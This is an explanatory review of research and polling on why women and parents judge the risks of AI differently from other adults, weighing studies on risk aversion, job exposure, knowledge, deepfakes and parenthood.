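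If caution about economic change explains the gap, similar gaps should appear for changes unrelated to AI. Magistro's team found one in attitudes to trade, where women tend to be more protectionist, and it was about as large as the AI gap. *The gender gap in attitudes toward workplace technological change* (Borwein, Magistro and colleagues, 2024) had already compared views of automation and AI with views of offshoring, the movement of jobs abroad. Using a survey of ten advanced economies, it found a significant gender gap in views of automation and AI, according to the University of Oxford.

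### Are women more cautious in general?

Economists disagree about whether women are more risk-averse than men. In a 2009 review of the research, Rachel Croson and Uri Gneezy concluded that "women are indeed more risk averse than men." The economist Julie Nelson disputes this. In *Are Women Really More Risk-Averse than Men?* (2012), she re-examined data from 28 articles and found much smaller and more mixed differences than the usual summary implies.

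The published version, Nelson (2015), covers 35 works. In most of them, the distributions for women and men overlapped by more than 80%. Nelson also argues in *The power of stereotyping and confirmation bias to overwhelm accurate assessment* (2014) that economists tend to notice results that fit the stereotype of the cautious woman. They then treat a statistically significant difference in averages as a trait of women in general.

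In an article for Evonomics, Nelson put the best estimate of the difference in risk-taking between men and women at about 0.13 standard deviations, which means the two distributions overlap by roughly 95%. A randomly chosen man would be a bigger risk-taker than a randomly chosen woman about 54% of the time.

A gender difference of 0.13 standard deviations in general caution is too small to produce the whole gender gap in views of AI. The part of a gap that a mediator explains is roughly the difference in the mediator multiplied by its correlation with the outcome, all in standard deviations. Because a correlation cannot exceed 1, general caution could account for at most 0.13 of an AI gap of 0.2, and only if it completely determined people's views of AI. With a correlation of 0.3, which would be fairly high for survey data, it would account for about 0.04.

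The size of the difference also depends on how researchers measure caution. In a popular method devised by Charles Holt and Susan Laury, participants make ten choices between two lotteries, one with similar prizes and the other with very different ones, and the odds change from choice to choice. In *A Reconsideration of Gender Differences in Risk Attitudes* (2016), Antonio Filippin and Paolo Crosetto gathered data from 54 experiments using this method, with about 7,000 participants. Fewer than 10% of the experiments showed a gender difference. Pooling all the data produced a statistically significant but negligible difference.

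Only 20 of the more than 500 papers citing Holt and Laury's method reported results by gender. Studies that find no gender difference are less likely to report that result, so the difference may have looked more consistent than it was.

Filippin and Crosetto noticed that gender differences tended to appear in tasks with a safe option and fixed odds. They then altered three common tasks to test whether the safe option itself was responsible, and concluded that it was (*Safe Options Induce Gender Differences in Risk Attitudes*, 2017). Other economists think the simplicity of the task matters. Crosetto and Filippin (2023) acknowledge that one experiment presented Holt and Laury's choices one at a time and found gender differences only in some of these simpler versions.

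Magistro's lottery was a single choice with a safe option and fixed, even odds. That kind of question is the most likely to show a gender difference, so the lottery is weak evidence that women are more cautious in general. It may be better evidence that women have a stronger preference for certainty, which would fit the result of the experiment. Many people may also see doing without AI as the safe option, even though an employer that avoids AI could lose business and cut jobs anyway.

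### Jobs exposed to AI

Women's jobs are more exposed to AI than men's, partly because women do most clerical work. The International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for work, has ranked occupations by how many of their tasks generative AI could perform. In high-income countries the most exposed category covers 9.6% of women's employment and 3.5% of men's, according to *AI and the Reproduction of Health Inequity*.

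Exposure to AI does not always put workers at risk, because AI can replace some and make others more productive. Magistro and her co-authors write that women are more exposed in both kinds of job. Ulea (2026), in *Women are more sceptical of AI than men*, quotes them as saying that the long-term consequences "remain fundamentally uncertain." A clerk and a doctor, for example, may both have highly exposed jobs but very different reasons to welcome or fear AI.

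The difference in exposure is also too small to explain much of the gender gap by itself. The share of workers in the most exposed jobs is 6.1 percentage points higher among women than among men. If people in those jobs rated AI two points riskier than everyone else on Magistro's scale, that difference would add about 0.12 points to the gap, a quarter of the 0.49 points the team found. They would have to rate it eight points riskier to produce the whole gap. Moderately exposed jobs could also add to the gap, but many adults have no job, which would reduce the effect of job differences overall.

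Magistro's team measured exposure mainly by education, reasoning that graduates can adapt more easily, and checked the results with occupation-based measures. Graduates saw less risk in AI than people without degrees, but women saw more risk than men at the same level of education. Education is also an odd explanation for women's greater concern, because women are overtaking men in higher education (Hedrih, 2026, *Women perceive AI as riskier than men do, study finds*).

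Exposure was not especially important to cautious women either. The Brighter Side of News reports that it made somewhat more difference to the views of cautious men. The PNAS Nexus article calls risk aversion and exposure the "two key drivers" of the gap, but its evidence for exposure is considerably weaker.

Comparing women and men in the same job would be a better test. A Danish study, *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025), did this for the use of ChatGPT in its early years, though not for perceived risk. It found that women were 15.9 percentage points less likely than men in the same occupation to have used ChatGPT for work. The gap was still 11.8 points among people in the same workplace with similar tasks, after adjusting for age, experience and earnings. If perceived risk follows the same pattern, most of the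 gender gap would remain between colleagues who do similar work.

### Knowledge and confidence

Women may see more danger in AI because they have had less chance to learn about it. Magistro attributes part of the gap to upbringing and exclusion, since schools and families steer boys more than girls towards mathematics and science. Researchers at Stanford, Harvard and Berkeley found that women were less familiar with AI tools and gave up on them sooner, according to Fortune (2026).

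Russo, Romano and colleagues (2025) measured several of these differences together in *Gender differences in artificial intelligence*. They recruited 335 adults through convenience sampling, which means taking whoever is easy to reach. Nearly all were Italian, their average age was 30, and almost half had no job. The study measured AI anxiety with 21 statements such as "Learning how an AI technique/product works makes me anxious." The effect sizes below are calculated from the published averages and standard deviations.

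| | Women | Men | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI anxiety (1 to 7) | 4.00 | 3.52 | 0.41 |
| Positive attitudes to AI (1 to 5) | 2.97 | 3.40 | −0.57 |
| Use of AI (1 to 7) | 3.21 | 4.37 | −0.61 |
| Perceived knowledge of AI (1 to 7) | 2.99 | 4.17 | −0.77 |

Men and women differed most in perceived knowledge of AI, but this knowledge was not associated with positive attitudes once age, anxiety and use were controlled for. People who had used AI more did have a better opinion of it, but as with chatbots in America, they may equally have used it more because they already liked it.

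More anxious people had less positive attitudes toward AI, and this link was about twice as strong for men as for women. In Russo and colleagues' model, women's attitudes were about 0.36 points less positive than men's among people one standard deviation below average in anxiety, but the gap was close to zero among people one standard deviation above average. The researchers suggest that upbringing makes many women feel distant from technology even if it does not frighten them, whereas men's attitudes depend more on how anxious they feel.

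Magistro's team found almost the reverse, with a gap among cautious people and none among risk-takers. The studies measured different things, and someone who avoids gambling may feel calm about AI. But together they do not support the explanation that women are more fearful and that fear produces the whole gap. Anxiety about AI is also so close to an opinion of AI that it explains little about where that opinion came from.

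Differences in knowledge do not seem to explain the gap, because it persists among women and men with similar training. Earlier research on nuclear power found that women scientists saw more risk than their male colleagues, and the gap also appears among AI experts. In *Artificial intelligence anxiety, digital well-being, and future career concerns*, a study of engineering and information technology students in Jordan, the gender difference in AI anxiety was equivalent to about 0.45 standard deviations, no smaller than the difference in Russo's general sample.

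Confidence does not explain the gender gap in every case either. *Exploring perceived AI substitution in future accounting frameworks* measured how much 512 people trusted AI and how able they felt to adapt to it. Women and men scored almost the same on both, but women were 0.37 standard deviations more anxious.

One exception is *Educational gaps and factors associated with artificial intelligence adoption among Egyptian periodontists*, a survey of 275 Egyptian gum specialists. It found no significant gender difference in knowledge of AI or concern about it, and more women than men were heavy users. This fits the knowledge explanation, but one small survey of a single profession cannot outweigh the studies in which equally trained men and women still differed. Training people about AI may still change how they use it, but it would probably not remove the gender gap in perceived risk.

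### Concern for other people

Women score higher than men on many survey measures of compassion and support for equality, so they may worry more about what AI will do to others. The Washington Times (2025) reports an American study in which women were more sceptical than men about AI's ethics, fairness and transparency, particularly in workplace decisions. But concern about fairness can also reflect self-interest, since a woman who objects to biased hiring software may be worried about her own job applications.

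If women rate AI as riskier simply because they are more concerned for others, the gender gap should be wider when people judge AI's effect on society than when they judge its effect on themselves. Pew's February 2026 survey found nearly identical gaps on the two questions. Any extra concern women have for others seems to be matched by about as much extra concern for themselves.

*Women Worry, Men Adopt?* (Stephany and Duszynski, 2026) makes the most detailed case for social concern as an explanation. It uses a nationally representative British government survey of 9,172 adults from 2023 and 2024. Overall, 15.5% of women and 20.9% of men used generative AI for personal purposes at least weekly. Stephany and Duszynski counted how many of four AI risks (to mental health, the climate, data privacy and jobs) each person saw. They call this count an index of societal risk, though people can also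 fear for their own privacy or job.

Random forests, which combine many decision trees that sort people by their answers, predicted frequent use separately for women and men in three age groups. Among adults aged 18 to 35, the risk index was the second most important predictor for women and the fifth for men. In the middle group it ranked first for both, and over the age of 50 it ranked first for women and second for men. The models were not very accurate. Given one person who was a frequent user and one who wasn't, they would pick the frequent user 61% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

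These rankings show that perceived risk was more useful for predicting women's use, but they do not show that worry made women use AI less. The figures for the 2024 survey, in the paper's appendix, point to a different pattern. They show the share who used AI at least weekly:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 14.7% | 20.4% |
| See a risk to mental health | 13.9% | 33.4% |
| See a risk to the climate | 18.7% | 27.8% |
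| See a risk to data privacy | 11.8% | 21.0% |
| See a risk to jobs | 11.9% | 18.7% |

Stephany and Duszynski emphasise that the gap in AI use between women and men was widest among people who saw a risk to mental health. The gap was wide because men who saw this risk used AI far more than other men did, while women who saw it used AI almost as often as women in general. Women who worried about the climate also used AI more than the average woman. Only women who worried about privacy or jobs used it less, by about 3 points. Age may explain some of this, since young people use AI most and may be more aware of certain risks.

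The paper reports a 45.7-point difference in use between women and men who saw a risk to mental health and also rated their own knowledge of AI highly, the largest difference among many combinations. The paper included groups with as few as 50 people, for which the margin of error would be about 28 points.

Stephany and Duszynski then compared the two years by matching each 2023 respondent with 2024 respondents of the same gender and similar age, education and occupation. Among women aged 18 to 35, frequent use rose from 14% to 34% when the 2024 respondent was more optimistic about AI's effect on society. The rise for men, from 22% to 38%, was not statistically significant. Greater self-rated knowledge of AI was associated with a significant rise for men (19% to 46%) but not for women (18% to 31%).

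The researchers acknowledge that this method, matching repeated cross-sections, cannot show that optimism causes use. The two surveys reached different people, so if a pessimistic 28-year-old graduate in 2023 is matched with an optimistic one in 2024, neither has necessarily changed her mind. The optimist may have liked AI because she had already found it useful, or her employer may have introduced her to it, which could have raised both her optimism and her use. Matching on age and education does not rule out either possibility, and use was growing between the two surveys anyway.

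The contrast between women and men is also weaker than it sounds. Optimism was associated with a 20-point rise in use among women and a 16-point rise among men. Only one of these rises was statistically significant, but that doesn't mean they differ significantly from each other. Following the same people over time would show whether changes in optimism come before changes in use. A stronger test would be an experiment that gave randomly chosen people credible news of better safeguards.

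One old theory holds that women's concern for others comes from caring for children. If so, mothers should be more worried about AI than other women of the same age.

### Sexual deepfakes

Deepfakes are realistic images, recordings or videos made with AI, often of real people. Some show women naked or having sex, and are made without the women's consent. Ulea lists sexual deepfakes among the harms of AI that fall mainly on women, and it would be reasonable for women to rate AI as riskier than men do because of these deepfakes.

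Research on other online abuse makes this plausible. Stephany and Duszynski cite a British survey by Florence Enock and colleagues (2024), which found that women were more afraid of online harms than men, even though similar shares of each had experienced them. Women and men may also imagine different things when a pollster asks about the misuse of AI, as with "violent crime" in the older surveys.

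No study has shown that fear of deepfakes explains the gender gap in views of AI. Researchers could test this directly by asking people how much they worry about sexual deepfakes of themselves or people they know, then checking whether the gap shrinks when they compare women and men who worry equally. If this fear explains much of the gap, the gap should also be widest among young people, since girls and young women are probably the most likely targets, and it should grow after widely reported cases.

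The evidence suggests that deepfakes explain at most part of the gender gap. Women were already less enthusiastic about AI than men in 2021, before image generators were widely available, and the gap has stayed about the same size as these tools have spread. The Maryland poll found almost no gender gap in concern about identity theft or impersonation, although that question would have made many people think of fraud.

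### Women's caution or men's confidence?

Most of these explanations treat men's views as normal and ask why women's are different. Stephany and Duszynski object that women may be responding reasonably to real harms, and that men's lower concern should not be the standard for everyone. Research on the white male effect made the same shift in the 1990s, when Flynn and colleagues began asking why white men saw so little risk.

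A survey gap alone cannot show which group has misjudged the danger, since many of the harms people fear from AI lie in the future. Magistro's experiment provides better evidence because participants knew the odds. When there was only a 30% chance of net job gains, men's support averaged 2.98 on a five-point scale, almost exactly neutral. The men may have been overconfident, or they may have thought that higher productivity was worth losing some jobs.

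Views on regulation give more support to the argument about men's confidence. ScienceBlog reports that in the same study, women's support for government intervention rose as job losses became more likely, while men's barely changed. Since women responded to the information, the men's lack of response seems to need explaining. Some men may have held opinions about regulation that no estimate of job losses would change.

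"Don't know" answers are similarly ambiguous. Women's greater uncertainty about AI's benefits in Magistro's survey could reflect ignorance, or it could accurately reflect how little anyone knew in 2023. Russo's large gap in perceived knowledge is also ambiguous, because people rated themselves. Stephany and Duszynski cite research in which women were less confident than men in science and technology even when they performed equally well. Having people predict their scores on a short AI test before taking it would show whether women underestimate their knowledge, men overestimate theirs, or both.

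Researchers could apply the same method to risk by asking women and men for the probability of events whose outcomes will soon be known, such as a given fall in clerical employment within two years, and comparing their forecasts with what happens.

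## Does having children change how people judge danger?

Most research on whether parents judge danger differently from other adults concerns pollution, radiation and climate change. The simplest hypothesis is that having a child raises perceived risk because it gives people someone to protect. A second, which environmental psychologists call the legacy hypothesis, is that parents also see more risk in dangers that would arrive after their own deaths, because their children may live to see them.

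The parental roles hypothesis predicts that mothers, as the main carers, become more concerned about health and therefore about the environment, while fathers, as breadwinners, think more about income and less about the environment. If this is right, having children widens the gender gap in environmental concern, but comparing all parents with all non-parents might show no difference because the two changes cancel out.

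If parents and non-parents judge danger differently, having children may not be the cause. People who become parents could already be more settled or more cautious than those who don't, for example. Researchers call this selection, and they can't easily distinguish it from an effect of parenthood by surveying people only once.

### Comparing parents with other people

Debra Davidson and William Freudenburg discussed the parental roles hypothesis in a 1996 review of research on gender and environmental concern. Thomas, Fisher and colleagues (2017) write in *The impact of parenthood on environmental attitudes and behaviour* that the evidence, including that review, supports the hypothesis better for mothers than for fathers.

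Even for mothers, the evidence is mixed. Thomas and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Aaron McCright that found no link between parenthood and concern about climate change in either gender. In a 1997 study by Jean Blocker and Douglas Eckberg, people with children were less concerned about the environment on several measures. *Explaining gender differences in concern about environmental problems in the United States*, which used Gallup surveys from the 2000s, found no support for explanations based on the different social roles of women and men. It found weak but consistent support for the idea that women worry more than men about environmental problems that threaten health.

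When Flynn and colleagues tested the white male effect, they controlled for seven traits, including children under 18 in the household. The effect barely shrank, so differences in who had children at home cannot explain it. But they did not report whether people with children gave higher risk ratings. They also appear to have assumed that children affect women's and men's ratings equally. If so, they could not have detected the pattern that the parental roles hypothesis predicts.

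The result can also depend on whether researchers ask about judgements or feelings. Ekholm and Olofsson (2017), in *Parenthood and Worrying About Climate Change*, analysed answers from 1,376 people in Sweden, a response rate of 39%. Parents were more worried than non-parents on all three questions about feelings, but parenthood was not significantly associated with estimates of the risk.

In Britain, PH-PRU (2024) found that parents were more concerned than non-parents about climate change, including its effects on children and future generations. But both groups were most concerned about essentials such as food and water, and children's health was not among the public's main concerns.

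### Reminding people that they are parents

Researchers cannot randomly assign parenthood, but they can control whether people are thinking about their children when they answer. Eibach and Mock (2011), in *The vigilant parent*, did this in two experiments with parents and non-parents. Parents who had their parental role in mind saw more risk and made more cautious choices in the first experiment, and trusted strangers less in the second.

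These experiments show that the parental role can influence judgement, but not that becoming a parent does, because they compared parents who received a reminder of that role with parents who did not. If the effect depends on a reminder, it may come and go over a day, and a questionnaire that starts with questions about family could make parents look more worried than one that ends with them.

Thomas and colleagues describe a 2014 experiment by Branden Johnson in which people reacted more negatively to the risk from asbestos when asked to imagine themselves as parents. Having children at home appeared to make no difference. People without children evidently know how parents are expected to react, but parents do not necessarily react that way unprompted.

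### Willingness to take risks around a first birth

Panel studies, which survey the same people repeatedly, come closer to measuring the effect of having a child. *Parenthood and Risk Preferences* (Görlitz and Tamm, 2015) used a German survey in which people rated their general willingness to take risks from 0 (not at all willing) to 10 (very willing). The data covered about 29,000 people between 2004 and 2012, 1,243 of whom had their first child in that period.

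Görlitz and Tamm estimated a fixed-effects model, which in simplified form is

$$y_{it} = \alpha_i + \sum_k \beta_k B_{kit} + \gamma X_{it} + \varepsilon_{it}$$

*y* is the rating that person *i* gives in year *t*, and α is that person's usual rating. Each *B* equals 1 when the person is *k* years from a first birth and 0 otherwise, so each β measures how far people's ratings are from their usual level at that stage. *X* contains age, the year and the birth of a second child, and ε is the unexplained remainder. The model compares each person's ratings with their own usual level, so lifelong differences between parents and non-parents cannot produce the result.

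| Time relative to first birth | Change for women | Change for men |
|---|---|---|
| Two years before | −0.25 | −0.32 |
| One year before | −0.35 | −0.24 |
| First year after | −0.60 | −0.36 |
| Child aged 1 | −0.42 | −0.42 |
| Child aged 5 | −0.53 | −0.30 |
| Child aged 10 to 12 | −0.38 | −0.29 |
| Child aged 16 to 18 | −0.11 | −0.18 |

The largest fall was about a quarter of a standard deviation for women and a fifth for men. A second child made no significant difference.

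The fall began two years before the birth, and so before the pregnancy. Some people may become cautious because they are planning a family. Others may settle down for different reasons, and become both more cautious and more likely to have children. The model accounts for permanent differences between people, but not for changes like these. Controlling for marriage did not change the result, but marriage is only one sign of settling down.

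Görlitz and Tamm conclude that the effect disappears as children grow up. The evidence is clearer for women, whose estimate dropped close to zero by the time the child was 16. The men's estimate stopped being statistically significant much earlier, but it was almost the same when the child was 10 to 12 as at age 5. The margin of error had grown, so the data cannot show whether fathers' caution faded.

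Mothers and fathers both became more cautious, although the parental roles hypothesis predicts that they will diverge. In the first year, women's willingness to take risks fell by 0.24 points more than men's, with a margin of error of roughly 0.34, so the true difference could be zero or fairly large. Among people without children, women scored 0.66 points lower than men on willingness to take risks, compared with 0.90 points lower among parents, so children are not the main source of the gender gap.

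Willingness to take risks differs from perceived risk. Someone may give up motorcycling after having a child because an accident would now hurt the child as well, without thinking accidents any more likely. The published version of the study, *Parenthood, risk attitudes and risky behavior* (Görlitz and Tamm, 2020), found that parenthood changed people's attitudes to risk but not how much risk they took in the labour market.

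### Environmental attitudes before and after a birth

If children make people more concerned about the future, new parents should adopt greener attitudes and habits. Thomas and colleagues tested this with a panel of 18,176 people in Britain, including 1,656 who had a baby between two rounds of questions about three years apart. The baby was the first child for 740 of them. The survey measured three attitudes to a green lifestyle and how often people did 11 things to help the environment.

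After correction for the large number of comparisons, people who had a baby changed significantly on three measures, all in the opposite direction to the one the legacy hypothesis predicts. They became less likely to put on extra clothes instead of turning up the heating, to use public transport instead of driving, and to share cars. The 361 new mothers showed no significant change on any of the 14 measures. First-time parents who had been concerned about the environment before the birth developed a slightly stronger desire to live more sustainably, but their behaviour did not change significantly.

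The researchers call these effects very small because the standardised coefficients were only −0.03. The coefficients are small partly because only 9% of the sample had a baby. Those who had a baby differed from those who didn't by about a tenth of a standard deviation, which is still small. The behaviours are also a poor guide to perceived risk, since a couple who heat the house more for a newborn may be just as worried about the climate as before.

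Milfont, Poortinga and Sibley's *Does having children increase environmental concern?* (2020) examined beliefs more directly. The researchers announced their main analysis in advance, which made it harder to select a favourable result afterwards. The study followed 23,027 New Zealanders through up to seven annual surveys and recorded 1,522 births. None of the six measures changed significantly after a birth, and mothers and fathers did not differ reliably. For belief that climate change is real, the estimated change was −0.003 standard deviations, with a plausible range from −0.06 to 0.06. But only about 400 of the births were first children, so the study provides weaker evidence about becoming a parent than about having another child.

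By contrast, *Valuing the Future* (Gazmararian, 2024) found that becoming a parent raised support for immediate action on climate change by 4.3 percentage points. The panel study followed 9,500 American adults from 2010 to 2014 and compared the 187 who became parents with similar people who did not. The increase equals about eight of the new parents changing their answer, so the finding needs repeating in a larger sample.

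The studies could all be right, because a parent may want the government to act on climate change but still need a car. Gazmararian attributes parents' increased support for climate policy to greater concern for the distant future rather than higher perceived risk, and the result held after controlling for perceived risk. In an accompanying experiment, asking parents to write about their children also increased their support. But Horn and Kiss, in *Do individuals with children value the future more?*, found that people with children were generally no more patient than people without, which weakens this explanation.

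How people see the future may affect whether they choose to have children. Voorintholt, van den Berg and Soetevent (2025), in *For the Future of Our Grandchildren*, criticise the British and New Zealand studies for not discussing this problem. They studied grandparents instead, because people do not decide when their children have babies. Their sample was 6,216 British parents aged 40 to 79, who said how far they agreed that the effects of climate change were too distant to worry them.

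Grandparents aged 50 to about 65 were less worried than other parents of the same age, by around 0.2 points on a five-point scale. A first test of whether grandchildren caused the difference used data on the 562 people who became grandparents during the six years between surveys. Their worry did not change significantly compared with other people's.

The second test used the sex of people's first child, which is effectively random. Women have children earlier than men on average, so people whose first child is a daughter tend to become grandparents sooner. If having grandchildren increased worry about the climate, these people should be more worried at a given age. The researchers found no such effect, which suggests that grandparents' lower worry was due to selection.

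This second test works only if daughters do not affect their parents' worries in some other way, but they might. Newswise's *Parents of newborn daughters take fewer risks, study suggests* reports that parents of newborn daughters were almost twice as risk-averse as parents of sons in a study in British and Ukrainian hospitals. But if daughters also make parents worry more about the climate, grandchildren should have appeared to increase worry, so this cannot easily explain why the researchers found no effect.

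### Parents after Fukushima

The 2011 accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan confronted parents with a local threat, whereas climate change is a distant one for most families in these studies. *Postpartum Mental Health of Mothers in Fukushima* reports surveys of mothers about four years after they first took part in a study of pregnancy and birth. Among those who joined in the 2011 fiscal year, 94% had at least one of six anxieties about radiation, most often about their child's health, compared with 85% of those who joined in 2014.

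Mothers' concern about food, water, outdoor play and children's health fell sharply, while concern about genetic effects fell slowly and concern about stigma hardly changed. The figures come from different groups of mothers, so they do not show that individual mothers became less worried.

Fear for children was common in the wider population too. *Bipolarization of Risk Perception about the Health Effects of Radiation*, a 2014 survey of 285 residents of a village within 30 kilometres of the plant, found that 54% were anxious about radiation's effects on children. None of these figures compare parents with non-parents, so they can't show how much of the anxiety came from having a child.

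Nurses' notes from parenting consultations in Fukushima City are a rare record from before the accident. *Leveraging public health nurses for disaster risk communication in Fukushima City* found that mothers raised more medical concerns about their children in 2011, and by 2012 were asking technical questions about radiation and thyroid screening. Some disagreed with their husbands about the danger. *Negative Aspects of Self-Imposed Evacuation among Mothers of Small Children* describes similar conflicts between mothers who had chosen to leave and their husbands, friends and neighbours. These disagreements fit the parental roles hypothesis, but the evidence comes from mothers' accounts, and women who moved away were probably among the most worried.

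Parenthood may matter most when people see an immediate danger to their own child. Thomas and colleagues cite interviews in which new mothers switched to greener cleaning products to protect the baby from chemicals, but also used more energy to keep the baby warm. A focus on immediate danger would explain why mothers near Fukushima were so anxious while new parents in Britain and New Zealand hardly changed their views of the environment. This is a conjecture, because none of the panel studies asked the same new parents about both local and distant hazards.

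### Can caregiving explain the gender gap?

In *Gender, Race, and Risk Perception*, Kahan and his co-authors reject the idea that women see more risk because they are caregivers. They argue that caregiving cannot explain racial differences in risk perception. It also cannot explain why African-American men gave risk ratings similar to women's, since these men are presumably no more inclined to care for others than white men are.

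Defenders of the caregiving explanation could reply that gender and race affect perceived risk for different reasons, with caregiving raising women's ratings and discrimination raising Black men's. This reply is consistent with the analysis by Satterfield and colleagues, who found that feelings of vulnerability and injustice played a part in perceived risk, but that gender still predicted it after they controlled for those feelings. The objection therefore shows that caregiving can't explain the whole white male effect, but caregiving could still explain the gender gap.

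The panel studies are a bigger problem for the caregiving explanation. If looking after a child creates the gender gap, the gap should open after a birth, and no panel study has clearly shown that. Defenders of the explanation can still argue that girls learn to care for others long before they become mothers. The German figures for people without children are compatible with that argument, but also with any other explanation in which women and men differ before having children. A direct test would have to measure caregiving, for example by comparing women and men who spend the same amount of time looking after children or elderly relatives.

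## Are parents more worried about AI than other adults?

In the most direct comparison, parents were more positive about AI than other adults. YouGov polled two samples of about 1,100 American adults in spring 2026. Forty-four per cent of parents expected AI to have a positive effect on their own lives, compared with 27% of other adults. Parents were also more hopeful about AI and more trusting of it.

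| | Parents | Other adults | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expect a positive effect on their own lives | 44% | 27% | +17 |
| Feel hopeful about advances in AI | 34% | 21% | +13 |
| Feel excited | 28% | 13% | +15 |
| Feel curious | 39% | 29% | +10 |
| Have a great deal of trust in AI to give accurate information | 21% | 8% | +13 |
| Have a great deal of trust in AI to make ethical decisions | 12% | 4% | +8 |
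| Think it is a good idea to let children use AI | 30% | 13% | +17 |
| Think it is a bad idea to let children use AI | 42% | 58% | −16 |

YouGov's article does not give the number of parents, but its percentages for parents, other adults and the whole sample are consistent only if parents made up about a fifth of the sample, or roughly 220 people. With that many parents in a random sample, the margin of error for a gap between them and other adults would be about 9 or 10 points. A 17-point gap is too large to attribute to chance, while the 10-point gap in curiosity is borderline.

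Most of these questions measure hope, and a hopeful person can still be worried. Respondents could choose any number of feelings from a list, and adults overall most often chose "cautious" (54%) and "concerned" (47%), according to the full tables in YouGov (2026). YouGov's article compares parents with others on curiosity, hope and excitement, but not on caution, concern or fear, so parents may have chosen those last three as often as anyone else.

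Where YouGov published negative answers, parents were also less negative about AI than other adults. Forty per cent of parents thought it was a bad idea for parents to ask AI for parenting advice, compared with 52% of other adults. Thirty-seven per cent of parents thought AI would worsen the education of children born this year, compared with 51% of all adults. Even so, more parents expected AI to worsen education than to improve it (37% against 30%).

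### Mothers and fathers

YouGov's article compares mothers with fathers only on questions about parenting. Fathers were more favourable to AI on all of them.

| | Mothers | Fathers | Gender gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good idea to ask AI for parenting advice | 32% | 42% | −10 |
| Bad idea to ask AI for parenting advice | 40% | 40% | 0 |
| Good idea to let children use AI | 24% | 37% | −13 |
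| Bad idea to let children use AI | 43% | 42% | +1 |
| AI's effect on parenting will be more positive than negative | 12% | 24% | −12 |

The sample included only about 100 fathers and 120 mothers, so chance could have produced any one of these gaps. But Capita's *Parents Fear AI, But the Risk to Families Is Not Evenly Distributed* (2025) reports a similar pattern in an earlier poll, from October 2025, of parents with children under 12. In that poll, 26% of fathers and 13% of mothers expected AI to increase their family's long-term economic security. Forty-five per cent of mothers expected AI to threaten it, compared with 44% of all parents, so the share of fathers must have been almost as high as that of mothers.

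In both polls, mothers were less hopeful than fathers but hardly more negative. More of them were unsure or expected no change. Pew's February 2026 figures show that women in general are both less hopeful and more negative than men, so the gender gap in fear may be narrower among parents than among other adults. The samples are too small to establish this, and the questions differed.

In a 2023 poll by Axios and Morning Consult, 53% of women and 26% of men said they would not let their children use AI products, according to Brookings' *AI poses disproportionate risks to women* (2023). Only 4% of women would allow chatbots for any purpose, compared with 31% of men. Mothers may have relaxed since then as chatbots became familiar, or fathers may have grown warier. The question also changed, from what people would do with their own children to what is a good idea for parents in general, so the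 two polls do not establish a trend.

Fathers' enthusiasm probably doesn't explain the whole difference between parents and other adults. In YouGov's poll, 44% of parents expected AI to affect their own lives positively, compared with 37% of all men and 24% of all women. If mothers had been no more hopeful than women overall, about two-thirds of fathers would have had to expect a positive effect to produce the figure for parents. It is more likely that mothers were also more hopeful than other women.

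### Polls that leave out everyone else

Parents are thought to worry about AI largely because of polls that surveyed only parents. In Capita's poll, for example, 19% of parents expected AI to increase their family's economic security, 44% expected AI to reduce it, and 38% expected no meaningful change. These parents were pessimistic, but the poll can't show that they were more pessimistic than other adults. If half of childless adults expected AI to make them less secure, parents would be the less worried group.

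Capita's findings are compatible with YouGov's because the two polls asked about different things. A father who finds a chatbot useful every day may still expect AI to lower his pay. YouGov also conducted Capita's poll, so a difference between polling companies does not explain the contrast.

Other polls of parents have the same limitation:

- McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *What parents say about their teen’s AI use*, report a Pew survey of 1,458 parents of teenagers. Only 18% would be comfortable with their teenager getting emotional support or advice from a chatbot.
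- Common Sense Media (2026) found that more than half of American parents worried that AI would make it harder for their children to find jobs, and 84% worried about the misuse of children's data.
- National Parents Union (2026) asked 1,527 parents of public school students what effect AI was having on their child. Twenty-two per cent called it mostly positive, 18% mostly negative and 42% equally positive and negative.
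- Stone (2026), writing for the Institute for Family Studies, reports that about 40% of parents were concerned about AI's effect on their children's careers. Far fewer were concerned about how climate change might affect their children.

Some polls compare parents with teenagers rather than with other adults. Common Sense Media found that over half of American children aged 12 to 17 expected AI to benefit society, compared with under half of parents. *What Kids and Families Think About AI Across the EU* (Della Volpe, Arthur and colleagues, 2026), its later study of Denmark, the Netherlands, Poland and Spain, found that 59% of teenagers and 40% of parents thought AI would help society in the long term. At least 84% of parents were concerned about each of six possible harms, compared with 56% to 72% of teenagers.

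These gaps are between people in their forties and people aged about 15. A childless 45-year-old might answer exactly as a parent of the same age does, in which case the gaps would have nothing to do with parenthood.

### Who pays for polls of parents

Pew describes its aim as informing the public, journalists and decision-makers, but most of the other organisations behind these polls also campaign on behalf of families. Capita designs and promotes policies for families, and its article on the poll argues for retraining workers and regulating AI. Common Sense Media advocates policies to protect children online and announced its American results with a call for "strong guardrails". The Institute for Family Studies has repeatedly polled voters on federal attempts to block state AI laws and describes the results as "overwhelming bipartisan opposition" (Institute for Family Studies, 2026).

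A sponsor's interest can influence which questions a poll includes and which answers reach the headlines, though it does not make the poll false. These groups also have little reason to pay for a sample of childless adults, since their work is about families.

In September 2026, Hayden (2026) reported for the Institute for Family Studies that three in four parents with children in school supported pausing AI's introduction into the classroom. Terry (2026), in *Politically Divided Parents Find Common Ground in Concerns About AI in Schools*, describes a November poll in which 56% of parents of school-age children wanted schools to block students' use of AI completely, and a further quarter wanted less of it in school.

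*Protect and Prepare, Not Ban and Abandon* (2026), a National Parents Union campaign page, argues the opposite and says flatly that parents "don't want bans." Its main evidence is that 1% of parents want no screen time for learning and 11% want to ban screens for the youngest pupils. Those questions were about screens in general, so a parent could accept educational videos and still want the school to block chatbots.

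In the National Parents Union's spring poll, 63% of parents thought it important for their child's school to teach students how to use AI effectively, although only 17% put this among the most important things for the school to do. This finding is easier to reconcile with the November poll than the slogans suggest, because many parents may want schools to teach students about AI but not want students to write essays with it. *Parents Want Schools to Teach Responsible AI* (Holquist, 2026) found that parents of middle and high school students wanted schools to teach responsible use and also worried about the effect on learning.

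### Could age explain the difference?

Many adults without a child under 18 are retired, so parents could appear more hopeful about AI simply because they are younger on average.

In a February survey by Pew Research Center (2026), 26% of the most hopeful age group expected AI to have a positive effect on them personally, compared with 17% of the least hopeful. Even if every parent belonged to the most hopeful age group and every other adult to the least hopeful, age alone would produce a gap of only 9 points between parents and others. Age therefore could not fully explain a gap of 17 points if the two polls were comparable.

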